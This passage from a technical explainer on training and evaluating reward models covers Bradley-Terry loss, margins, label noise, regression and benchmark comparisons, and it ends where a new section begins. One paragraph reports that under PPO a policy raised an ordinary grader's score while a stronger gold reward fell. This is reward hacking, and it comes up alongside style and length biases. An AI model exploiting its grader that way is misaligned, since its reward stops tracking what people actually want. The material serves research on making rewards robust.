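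The choice of starting model can matter more than these settings. Ahrabian and colleagues found that the best models of a given size beat the usual choice, Llama 3, by 3% to 14% on RewardBench. Fine-tuning the starting model to imitate good answers also helps. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9 as a reward model, and a version fine-tuned this way scored 84.2. Further training on preferences or checkable tasks before the reward modeling lowered the score by 3–5%.

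### Why scores are comparable only within a prompt

The loss contains only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to both responses changes nothing. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If $c(x)$ is any function of the prompt, then

$$\big(r(x,y_c)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_r)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$$

and the two reward functions fit the data equally well.

In a tournament, the players' scores normally share one free constant, because a chain of games connects any two players. Fang and colleagues note that a single ranking is impossible without such connections. Every pair in UltraFeedback compares two responses to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons connects responses to different prompts. The network still gives each prompt a general score level, because all prompts share the same weights, but training on the labels never corrects that level.

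The best reward model from Wang and colleagues gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and a response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one. A developer can't use such a model to keep every response that scores above a fixed threshold, but can use it to keep the best of ten responses to one prompt. Adding the same constant to the reward of every possible response to a prompt doesn't affect that choice or the penalized objective for policy training.

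Many developers still want scores near zero, and *reward centering* does this by adding a term to the loss:

$$\lambda\,\big(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

Hugging Face recommends $\lambda=0.01$ for the centering term but leaves it off by default. At that setting, the term adds 0.026 to the loss for rewards of 1.2 and 0.4, and pulls them towards 0.4 and −0.4, which are still 0.8 apart. Centering pulls the midpoint of a pair towards zero whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible, so it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

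Centering matters more when a developer compares several reward models. Melikidze and colleagues trained an ensemble of score heads and measured uncertainty by how much their scores differed. Without centering, the scores could drift to different levels, which would look like uncertainty even when the heads ranked the responses identically.

Comparing responses to different prompts would supply the missing connections. Sun and colleagues tried this with a reward model as the simulated labeler, and the resulting reward models selected better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The gain was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, so it probably came from the greater variety of the comparisons. The team tested the models on choosing among responses to one prompt, where the constants don't matter. It is also unclear how a person should compare a good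 translation with a good poem.

### Why margins keep growing

The *margin* is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. With one label per pair, the loss always falls as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. The loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. If the network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further, even though the network has learned nothing new about the responses.

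The margins stay small at first because similar pairs have conflicting labels. Suppose labelers choose the more detailed answer in 70% of similar cases, and the network can't yet distinguish between those cases. The best margin for all of them is then $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. After seeing the same pairs several times, a large network can memorize each pair's label, and every margin can grow.

This makes the model overconfident on new pairs. If it ranks one wrongly by 10 points, the loss on that pair is 10, about 14 times the loss from a coin-flip guess. Wang and colleagues found that training for more than one epoch led to much higher loss on held-out pairs and lower RewardBench scores. Stopping after one epoch helps because the network trains on each pair only once, before it can have memorized the label. Training for three epochs, as EasyDeL does, is therefore risky, at least without a check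 on held-out pairs.

Another response is to tell the model how large each margin should be. Where labelers or GPT-4 have recorded the strength of a preference $m$, developers can use it in two ways:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(d-m),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(d)$$

The margin loss, from Llama 2, requires a larger gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses when the preference is stronger. Wang and colleagues proposed the scaled loss, which counts a strong preference as if it occurred several times in the data. They used strengths of 1 (slightly better), 2 (better) and 3 (much better). On RewardBench, models trained with the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7.

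They explain the difference with a pair that has strength 3 and a predicted lead of 1. The ranking is correct, but the margin loss is 2.13, a large penalty for a correct answer, while the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model ranks the pair wrongly by 3 points, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00.

For UltraFeedback, the natural choice of $m$ is the gap between GPT-4's scores, which is how Hugging Face's example code computes it, but the scale needs care. If the overall scores are 9 and 3, the margin is 6. A reward model that scores the chosen response exactly 6 higher than the rejected one then still has a gradient weight of 0.5 on that pair, although under Bradley-Terry a difference of 6 already means odds of about 400 to 1 in favor of the chosen response.

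Neither version limits how far the chosen response's reward can rise above the rejected one's, because both losses keep falling as that gap grows. Centering doesn't limit the gap either, because rewards of 50 and −50 add up to zero and so aren't penalized. Swift, another training library, offers a loss that combines the margin and centering terms, and it doesn't limit the gap for the same reasons.

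Label smoothing limits the margin by replacing the certain label with a lower probability. If that probability is 90%, for example, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead adds a KL term to the loss and proves that the minimum is then at a preference probability below 1.

The evidence for these additions is mixed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, list RewardBench averages for a 2-billion-parameter model trained with each loss. With 400,000 training pairs, label smoothing raised the average from 68.2 to 70.6, but with 40,000 pairs it lowered it from 64.2 to 61.1. A margin term raised the average by about two points in both cases.

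### Random and systematic label errors

If labelers are right about a pair with probability $q$, the expected loss is lowest when $\sigma(d)=q$, so the best margin is

$$d=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

For a labeler who is right 80% of the time, this margin is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they made independent errors at the same rate on every pair, each would have been right about 84% of the time, and the margin would be about 1.63.

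Random errors therefore shrink the margins but don't change the order as long as $q$ is above one half. With these errors, the size of a margin depends on both how much better one response is and how consistently the labelers noticed the difference. GPT-4 was probably less reliable on reasoning prompts, so a model fitted to UltraFeedback may give smaller margins on those prompts for the same difference in quality.

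The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that labeling errors become rarer as the gap in score between two responses widens, which isn't always true. Suppose response A is better than B and B is better than C, and a careless labeler marks 20% of pairs wrongly, regardless of difficulty. A gap of 1.39 between neighbors would match the 80% rate at which A beats B and B beats C, but it would imply that A beats C 94% of the time, when the labeled rate is also 80%. The best fit puts neighbors 0.97 apart, which gives 73% for each neighboring pair and 87% for A against C. The fitted scores rank the responses correctly, but none of the three probabilities matches the labeled rate.

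Removing doubtful pairs makes a reward model more accurate. Wang and colleagues had three to five people label most pairs and dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement. When they put those tasks back, RewardBench accuracy fell from 93.7 to 92.7. UltraFeedback has only one labeler, so a developer can't filter it this way. In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, Lochab and Zhang (2025) instead refine a finished reward model, filtering out conflicting pairs and allowing for wrong labels. They report gains of up to 5.97% on safety-related tests.

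More data averages out random errors but not systematic ones, because the loss is the same whether a label reflects a bias or a genuine preference. Suppose GPT-4 picks the longer of two equally good responses 65% of the time. The best fit then gives the longer response a reward that is higher by $\ln(0.65/0.35)=0.62$, and more data only makes this estimate more precise.

Wang and colleagues found a possible example. Their best model, trained on human labels, trailed Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on RewardBench's hardest chat category. The gap was at most 2.2 points where people had supplied the test labels, but between 10.8 and 19.2 points where GPT-4 had. The Skywork model's training data included GPT-4's judgments, so it had probably learned GPT-4's particular preferences.

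A reward model can learn a labeler bias only if the bias depends on the response itself. Wang and colleagues' labelers slightly favored the response they saw second, choosing it in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. A Bradley-Terry reward model isn't given the order in which the labeler read the responses, so if that order is random, this bias acts as random noise.

### Cycles and divided opinions

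A Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, which implies a consistent order. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the model must predict that A beats C at a rate at least as high as either of those. But preferences can form a cycle. Fang and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one of the others and loses to the other. If each wins 90% of the time against the option it beats, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

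Cycles can arise even when every labeler is consistent. Suppose one third of labelers rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Then two thirds of all labelers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Pairs derived from UltraFeedback can't contain a cycle within one prompt, because GPT-4 gave each response a number and the pairs follow the order of those numbers. The data therefore fit the model's assumption of consistent preferences well. This fit results from how Cui and colleagues collected the ratings, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 or people would choose consistently in direct comparisons.

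Pooling preference labels hides disagreement between groups. If 60% of people strongly prefer a short answer and 40% strongly prefer a long one, the pooled labels give the short answer a reward $\ln 1.5=0.41$ higher. The difference would be the same if everyone weakly preferred the short answer and chose it 60% of the time. In both cases, a policy trained to maximize the reward will move towards the short answer for everyone.

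Statisticians handle this with mixture models, which fit a separate set of scores for each hidden group and estimate the groups' sizes. Fang and colleagues describe these models as appealing in practice but notoriously difficult to analyze. They would be of little use on UltraFeedback because GPT-4 produced all the labels, which therefore can't show where people disagree.

### Regression and joint training

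Because UltraFeedback contains ratings, developers can train a model to predict them directly instead of fitting it to preference pairs. The model has one output per aspect, and the loss is the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. A predicted 4 for truthfulness should mean the same on every prompt, so regression is better suited than a Bradley-Terry model to filtering a dataset by an absolute threshold.

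The two methods were hard to compare fairly because most datasets contain either ratings or preferences. Wang and colleagues collected both for the responses in HelpSteer2. Annotators rated each response on five aspects, then said which response in each pair they preferred and how strongly. All the models in the table started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

| Training objective | RewardBench average |
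|---|---|
| Regression on all five aspects | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with pairs derived from the ratings | 92.9 |

The best version of each method scored about the same. RewardBench has about 3,000 comparisons, so each average has a sampling error of roughly half a point. The team also chose among saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores, so all the figures are slightly too high.

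Doing both in sequence gave a better result, 93.7, but only with the separately collected preferences. Pairs derived from the ratings gave no improvement over regression alone. Ratings and preferences contain different information, since annotators consistently preferred one response 45.5% of the time when both had the same helpfulness rating.

Every pair in UltraFeedback comes from ratings, and binarizing them discards information. Regression on the ratings keeps that information, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that how well it works depends on the model. They trained on UltraFeedback's aspect ratings alone and got a RewardBench average of 76.3 from Mistral 7B but only 50.6 from Gemma 2B, which is no better than guessing. Regression has to predict GPT-4's rating of a response on each aspect, not only which response GPT-4 prefers, and that may be too hard for a small model.

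Zhang and colleagues propose training both objectives at once. Their network has two heads that share the same vector $f$, one for the single reward and one for the ratings $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w^\top(f_c-f_r)\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\,\big\|W^\top f-s\big\|^2$$

The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets. In the main test, 400,000 pairs came from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, and the ratings came from UltraFeedback. The table gives RewardBench averages.

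| Head that supplies the score | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, Gemma 2B | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| Aspect ratings, Gemma 2B | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Aspect ratings, Mistral 7B | 76.3 | 80.7 |

The ratings head improves most on the small model. The 4.6-point gain for the single reward is harder to interpret, because the joint model was also trained on the ratings and the figure for the Bradley-Terry model comes from an earlier paper. The joint model scores 1.3 points higher than the best of the other methods that Zhang and colleagues list.

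They also argue that joint training makes the reward harder to exploit. They prove that if the ratings and the pair labels broadly agree, a response with a high single reward must also have a reasonably high average rating. To test this, they trained Gemma 2B with PPO and measured the results with a *gold reward*, a stronger reward model that stands in for true preferences. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry grader, the gold reward rose slowly and then fell while the grader's own score kept climbing, but with the joint model the gold reward kept rising.

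These tests, however, used human ratings from HelpSteer2, so they don't show that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback would protect a policy equally well. The problem was also less clear with a stronger reward model. When Zhang and colleagues built the graders on Mistral 7B and used prompts unlike the training data, even the ordinary Bradley-Terry grader showed no obvious decline.

### When the correct order is enough

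Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs the Bradley-Terry formula. They argue that if a developer only wants the best response, any score that ranks the responses correctly is enough. For example, squaring or scaling up positive scores changes the implied probabilities but not which response scores highest.

A simpler method than fitting a Bradley-Terry model splits each pair into two separate examples, one labeled as a winner and the other as a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response. The classifier's output before the sigmoid is used as the reward. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this method works with any standard classifier, including decision trees.

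In more than 12,000 runs, classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, especially when labels were noisy. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels often have higher error rates than that, which would favor classifiers. However, these runs used small models trained on fixed numerical summaries of the text, with labels from a reward model, so the methods may rank differently when developers fine-tune a whole language model on GPT-4's ratings.

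The runs also tested only one use, choosing the best of 500 responses. The argument clearly holds there. It also holds for rejection sampling within each prompt and for labeling DPO pairs, because all three uses depend only on the order of the scores within a prompt.

In policy gradient training with a KL penalty, the size of the reward matters as well as the order it gives, because training weighs the reward against the penalty. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the best policy produces the higher-scoring one over the other with odds of $e^{d/\beta}$ to 1, where $d$ is the difference between their rewards and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. With $\beta = 0.5$, a difference of 0.8 gives odds of about 5 to 1. If a different reward model ranks the responses in the same order but with a difference of 2.4, the odds become about 120 to 1, and the policy almost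 stops producing the lower-scoring response.

The spacing between scores matters too, because policy gradient methods maximize the average reward. If three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, a policy that produces the worst and the best equally often averages 1.5, which is higher than the 1 from always producing the middle response. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 1.5, the order is the same, but the first policy averages only 0.75, so always producing the middle response is better.

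## How accurately small and large reward models rank responses

A reward model's ranking accuracy depends heavily on the test. A small model can agree with GPT-4 on 70% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs and still do barely better than guessing on RewardBench 2.

### What the tests measure

The simplest test uses the roughly 2,000 pairs that the Zephyr team held out of training when it binarized UltraFeedback. The better response in each pair is the one GPT-4 scored higher, so accuracy here measures agreement with GPT-4. The prompts and responses come from the same sources as the training data. Some pairs are near-ties, so even a good reward model scores below 100%.

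A reward model can do well on UltraFeedback without seeing the whole of each response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) describes reward models trained on responses cut to a fraction of their length. Test accuracy was 79.5% with full responses, 81.0% with the first half of each response and 76.4% with the first quarter. GPT-4 had judged the full responses, so something near the beginning must predict its judgments. A good opening may be a sign of a good response. But the reward model could also be using style, which shows in the opening, or length, since cutting both responses by the same proportion leaves the longer one longer.

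Human-labeled pairs show how closely GPT-4's preferences match people's. Cui and colleagues used comparisons of summaries, chatbot replies, answers written with the help of web search, and Reddit comments ranked by votes. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a larger test, PPE, with about 16,000 pairs that visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on. People often disagree about which response is better, as InstructGPT's labelers did, so accuracy between 70% and 80% can be close to the best possible.

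*RewardBench* (2024) has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response, covering chat, safety and reasoning. A pair may be a working program and the same program with a bug, or a refusal and a harmful answer. Random guessing scores 50%, and the best models now score above 95%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 leading open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer tests didn't consistently improve. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

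*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. For each prompt, in all but one domain, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions that people asked chatbots.

| Domain | Prompts | What separates correct from wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt |
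| Factuality | 475 | Wrong responses contain factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | Wrong responses refuse or comply when they shouldn't |
| Math | 183 | Wrong responses reach a wrong answer |
| Precise instruction-following | 160 | Wrong responses break a rule, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Ties | 102 | Several responses are correct, such as different colors of the rainbow |

In the Ties domain, every correct response should score higher than every wrong one. The gap between correct and wrong responses should also be larger than the spread among the correct ones, so that a policy doesn't learn to give the same correct answer, such as "red", every time. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. Small differences in the average therefore mean little, and Melikidze and colleagues treat anything under two points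 as noise.

Guessing scores 25% in the other five domains. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower than on RewardBench. Some of this drop comes from having to choose among four responses instead of two. In the standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several options, a correct response that beats each wrong one with odds of $w$ to 1 ranks first out of four with probability $w/(w+3)$. A model that is right on 75% of pairs ($w=3$) would then pick the correct response out of four 50% of the time, and one right on 90% of pairs ($w=9$) would do so 75% of the time.

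Other tests cover cases that RewardBench 2 leaves out. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists Long-form RewardBench, which tests how response length and the position of an error affect the score. It also lists Personalized RewardBench, where the responses are similar in overall quality and the right choice depends on the user.

### A high score on one test and a low score on another

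EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model* is a 184-million-parameter encoder, a type of language model that processes text in both directions and doesn't generate text. An individual developer trained it on 60,700 binarized UltraFeedback pairs with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, in a single pass on one consumer graphics card. The developer compared it with an older public encoder from the OpenAssistant project, a 435-million-parameter model trained on other preference data.

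| Test | 184M, UltraFeedback | 435M, other data |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 70.3 | 60.1 |
| RewardBench 2 average | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Math | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Safety | 35.8 | 36.7 |
| Factuality | 28.8 | 38.5 |
| Precise instruction-following | 23.1 | 26.9 |
| Focus | 15.8 | 27.7 |
| Ties | 1.4 | 12.0 |

The smaller model scores ten points higher than the larger one on UltraFeedback pairs but almost seven points lower on RewardBench 2. The developer concludes that it predicts UltraFeedback-style preferences but doesn't transfer, and advises anyone who needs a general-purpose reward model to use a different one. These are one person's measurements of one model, although the developer used the official RewardBench 2 code.

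The average of 25.3 makes the model look slightly worse than it is, because guessing would score much less than 25% on Ties. The model averages 30.1 over the other five domains. Its math score is clearly above chance, but its Focus score is clearly below, so it must be favoring something that the wrong responses have more of. The developer warns that the model favors long, elaborate answers regardless of correctness, which might explain the Focus score, but the developer doesn't measure the effect.

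UltraFeedback often pairs a response from a strong model with one from a weak model, so fluency, detail and length are good predictors of GPT-4's choice. These cues help much less on RewardBench 2. In its instruction-following domain, for example, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model, so the reward model can't rely on a strong model's style and has to detect whether a response breaks the rule in the prompt.

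### Reward models trained on UltraFeedback

In 2023, UltraRM was the strongest open reward model on human-labeled data. Cui and colleagues trained one version of this 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three human-labeled datasets. The table gives the percentage of human choices each version predicted correctly.

| Test set | UltraFeedback alone | With human-labeled data | Same source in the added data |
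|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful (chatbot replies) | 66.7 | 71.0 | Yes |
| OpenAI summaries | 66.8 | 74.0 | Yes |
| Stanford SHP (Reddit) | 68.4 | 73.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI WebGPT (answers from web search) | 65.1 | 65.2 | No |
| Average | 66.8 | 71.0 | |

Earlier open models with full results averaged between 54.5 and 60.1, so UltraRM learned a good deal about people's preferences from GPT-4's ratings. Adding human-labeled data raised its average by another 4.2 points, but nearly all of that gain came from the three sources included in the added data. On WebGPT, which the model had not trained on, the gain was 0.1 points. UltraRM seems to have learned from the added data what particular groups of labelers like, rather than how to judge responses better in general.

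Meta's private 70-billion-parameter reward model for Llama 2 scored 72.0 on Anthropic Helpful, 75.5 on the summaries and 80.0 on SHP. UltraRM came within 1.5 points on the first two with less than a fifth of the parameters. Meta also had its own human-labeled data, so the six-point gap on SHP may not come from model size.

More recent models get much better results from the same ratings. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets. One was a version of UltraFeedback that has about 340,000 pairs, according to *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), and the model trained on it scored 85.0 on RewardBench and 64.7 on RewardBench 2. Liu and colleagues don't name the starting model for this comparison, but they kept their own series to 8 billion parameters or fewer. A year earlier, Ivison and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model,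 also trained on UltraFeedback alone, scored only 61.0 on RewardBench. It learned from about 61,000 pairs and started from an older generation of language model, which probably both lowered its score. Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the original binarized pairs, and it scored 58.5 on RewardBench 2.

The fall from 85.0 on RewardBench to 64.7 on RewardBench 2 is almost exactly what the formula above predicts from the change of format, since 85% accuracy on pairs corresponds to 65% with four responses. Some top models dropped further than the formula predicts. INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, scored 95.1 on RewardBench, which corresponds to 87 with four responses, but it scored 76.5 on RewardBench 2. Developers had probably tuned such models to the older test, directly or through their choice of training data.

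UltraFeedback compares well with the newer datasets. The model trained on it averaged 68.8 over seven tests, while the best of the 39 averaged 69.4 and a model trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9. Its clearest weakness was predicting human votes. On PPE's pairs from Chatbot Arena, the UltraFeedback model was right 64.4% of the time, and a model trained on 100,000 Arena votes was right 69.4%. The Arena model had the advantage of familiar data, and it averaged only 61.7 over all seven tests.

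### What size adds and what data add

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of size by training models of several sizes in the same way, using the same 26 million preference pairs and the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

The collection started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Annotators checked fewer than 500,000 of these, using search engines and language models. A group of language models then labeled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had checked. Most of the collection had no human check. The team kept a pair if its label agreed with a reward model trained on the human-checked data and also with either a second reward model or the language models. They removed pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a test prompt, to keep test material out of the training data.

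| Starting model | Parameters | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 93.4 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 89.9 | 64.3 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 93.0 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 |

Larger models did better in both families. Much of the difference doesn't show up on RewardBench because the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models score close to its ceiling. Larger models also agreed more often with people's choices on a private test set, where agreement was 71.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 75.6% for the 4-billion-parameter one and 81.2% for the largest Llama model. GPT-4o agreed with people 74.3% of the time on the same set.

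The extra parameters helped with some tasks much more than others. Between the smallest and largest Qwen models, the score on Ties rose from 34.0 to 72.9 and on Factuality from 58.2 to 79.8. Larger language models store more facts, which should help them detect false claims. Math rose only from 71.6 to 77.0, and precise instruction-following from 40.0 to 49.1. The smallest model's math score was already slightly above the 69.9 of the much larger INF-ORM.

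Malik and colleagues extended the comparison to models with 70 billion parameters. They trained 120 Bradley-Terry models, varying the starting model, settings and data. One dataset, from the Tulu 3 project, has about 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o. The other, an earlier Skywork collection, has 80,000 pairs chosen from existing datasets. The next table compares their RewardBench 2 scores with those of Liu and colleagues.

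| What changed | What stayed the same | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | | | | |
| 0.6B to 8B | Qwen3, 26 million pairs | 61.3 | 78.2 | 16.9 |
| 1B to 8B | Llama 3, 26 million pairs | 64.3 | 84.1 | 19.8 |
| 8B to 70B | Llama 3.1 Instruct, both smaller datasets | 72.8 | 76.1 | 3.3 |
| 8B to 70B | Tulu 3 SFT, both smaller datasets | 68.2 | 72.2 | 4.0 |
| **Data** | | | | |
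| Tulu data to both datasets | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 72.8 | 3.4 |
| Tulu data to both datasets | Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 73.3 | 9.6 |
| Both datasets to 26 million pairs | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 84.1 | 11.3 |
| **Starting model** | | | | |
| Qwen3 to Llama 3.1 | 8B, 26 million pairs | 78.2 | 84.1 | 5.9 |
| Base to Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B, both smaller datasets | 64.9 | 72.8 | 7.9 |

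Below 8 billion parameters, size makes a large difference. From 8 to 70 billion it added only three or four points, about as much as adding 80,000 well-chosen pairs did for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Better data added 11 points to that model, enough to put it well ahead of the 70-billion-parameter one. (This last comparison spans two projects, which also used different training settings.)

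The table may underestimate what the largest models can do. Malik and colleagues searched widely for good settings at 8 billion parameters but tried only the best of them at 70 billion. Liu and colleagues ruled out 70-billion-parameter models, partly because of the cost, so it is unclear how much a model of that size would gain from training on the 26 million pairs.

More data helped only when the labels were good. In an earlier version of the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of using the same pool of preference pairs. After eight rounds of adding pairs, the average over six tests was 72.2 with the original labels, 74.2 when language models filtered the pairs without human guidance, and 79.0 with human-guided filtering. Adding back discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the last average to 83.0. In a later check, people agreed with 92% of the reversed labels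 in a random sample, so many public preference pairs seem to have the wrong response marked as chosen.

A reward model's strengths also depend on its training data. The Llama 8B model scored 75.4 on Factuality when trained on the Tulu data and 62.5 when trained on the Skywork data, but it scored 16 points higher on Focus with the Skywork data. Developers usually make only one pass through the data, but Malik and colleagues found that a second pass sometimes helped. Eight of the 18 best models they list were trained with two passes.

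*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, likewise found that size and the choice of starting model mattered most. It concludes that most earlier projects would have done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modeling. So for training on UltraFeedback, a good starting model with several billion parameters is a better first choice than a very large one, though UltraFeedback's labels still limit its accuracy.

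### Specialists with 400 million parameters

A small model can rank responses more accurately if it makes only one kind of judgment. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, fine-tuned encoders with 150 and 400 million parameters on public preference data, training separate models for chat, reasoning and safety. The table gives RewardBench scores.

| Model | Overall | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
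| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70B | 91.0 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| Three specialists, 400M each | 86.4 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 78.8 |
| Three specialists, 150M each | 78.4 | 78.4 | 83.3 | 73.5 |
| One model for everything, 400M | 75.6 | 79.2 | 76.7 | 71.0 |

The 400-million-parameter reasoning specialist matches a model 175 times its size. However, the single model for all three domains scores 11 points lower than the specialists, and even the 150-million-parameter specialists beat it. Pan also tried averaging the specialists' weights, but this didn't produce a model that worked well in all three domains. Chat was the weakest domain, though first fine-tuning on conversations raised its score to 83.9.

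Pan's encoders see both responses at once and fill in a blank with the number of the better one. They can compare responses but can't score one on its own, so they aren't Bradley-Terry reward models. The prompt also tells the model what to look for, such as mathematical or programming accuracy. Pan acknowledges that the comparison with ordinary reward models isn't like for like. The reasoning result also needs some caution because, as Liu and colleagues point out, RewardBench warns that its reasoning pairs may contain accidental cues to the right answer.

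To train a policy on mixed prompts, a developer would need to know which specialist to use for each prompt and convert its comparisons into scores. A 600-million-parameter Bradley-Terry model trained on the 26 million Skywork pairs avoids both problems and scores almost the same on RewardBench (85.2).

### Typical errors

Reward models tend to give higher scores to long, detailed and heavily formatted answers. RM-Bench measures this with pairs of responses that differ slightly in content, for example by a few words that introduce an error. The correct response has the more impressive style in easy pairs, the same style in normal pairs, and the less impressive style in hard pairs. A model that ignored style would score the same on all three.

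| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 (v0.2), 27B | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |

The 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy is about 35 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones. The older 70- and 340-billion-parameter models score within about a point of the 0.6-billion-parameter model on hard pairs. The 27-billion-parameter model gets more of these pairs wrong than right, so style often outweighs content in its scores. Within the Skywork-V2 series, the bias toward style shrinks as models grow. Size therefore helps when the data are good, but it doesn't remove a bias in the training labels.

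Reward models also give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on. Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's responses higher than other reward models did, and the same was true of Qwen and Tulu. Scores will probably be somewhat too high when the policy and the grader come from the same model family.

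**Unfamiliar prompts.** The 184-million-parameter encoder is an extreme case, but large models can also rank responses poorly on unfamiliar prompts. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 94.4 on RewardBench and 76.7 on RewardBench 2, but it matched PPE's human votes only 52.3% of the time and scored 53.4 on RMB, which covers 49 kinds of everyday task. The smallest Skywork-V2 model scored 65.3 on PPE's human votes and 74.5 on RMB. The variety and quality of its training data evidently mattered more than QRM-Gemma's larger size.

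OpenAssistant's encoder scored 82.8 on RewardBench's chat pairs but 38.5 on its reasoning pairs, where guessing would score 50. Larger and newer models do better, but they still misrank many answers to hard problems. On JudgeBench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions, the smallest Skywork-V2 model scored 67.6 overall and 59.5 on coding. INF-ORM scored 70.2 overall, and the best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 80.0.

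A scalar reward model scores an answer in one pass and cannot write out the steps of a problem. More parameters help, but writing out the steps seems to help more with hard reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 74.8 on JudgeBench at its low reasoning setting and 86.2 at its high one. On the knowledge questions, which more often depend on recalling a fact than on reasoning, the best 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 76.6, compared with 67.5 for o3-mini.

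## How reward scores are turned into training updates

Suppose a policy is answering the vitamin D question from UltraFeedback. It samples five responses, and a reward model scores them. (The scores here are invented.)

| Response | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | In the morning, with a meal that contains fat, and why | 2.0 |
| B | With any meal | 1.2 |
| C | A long list of guidelines and warnings | 0.9 |
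| D | At any time of day | 0.4 |
| E | Ask a doctor | −0.5 |

A developer can keep the best response, turn two of the responses into a preference pair, or use all five scores as numbers.

### Keeping the best response

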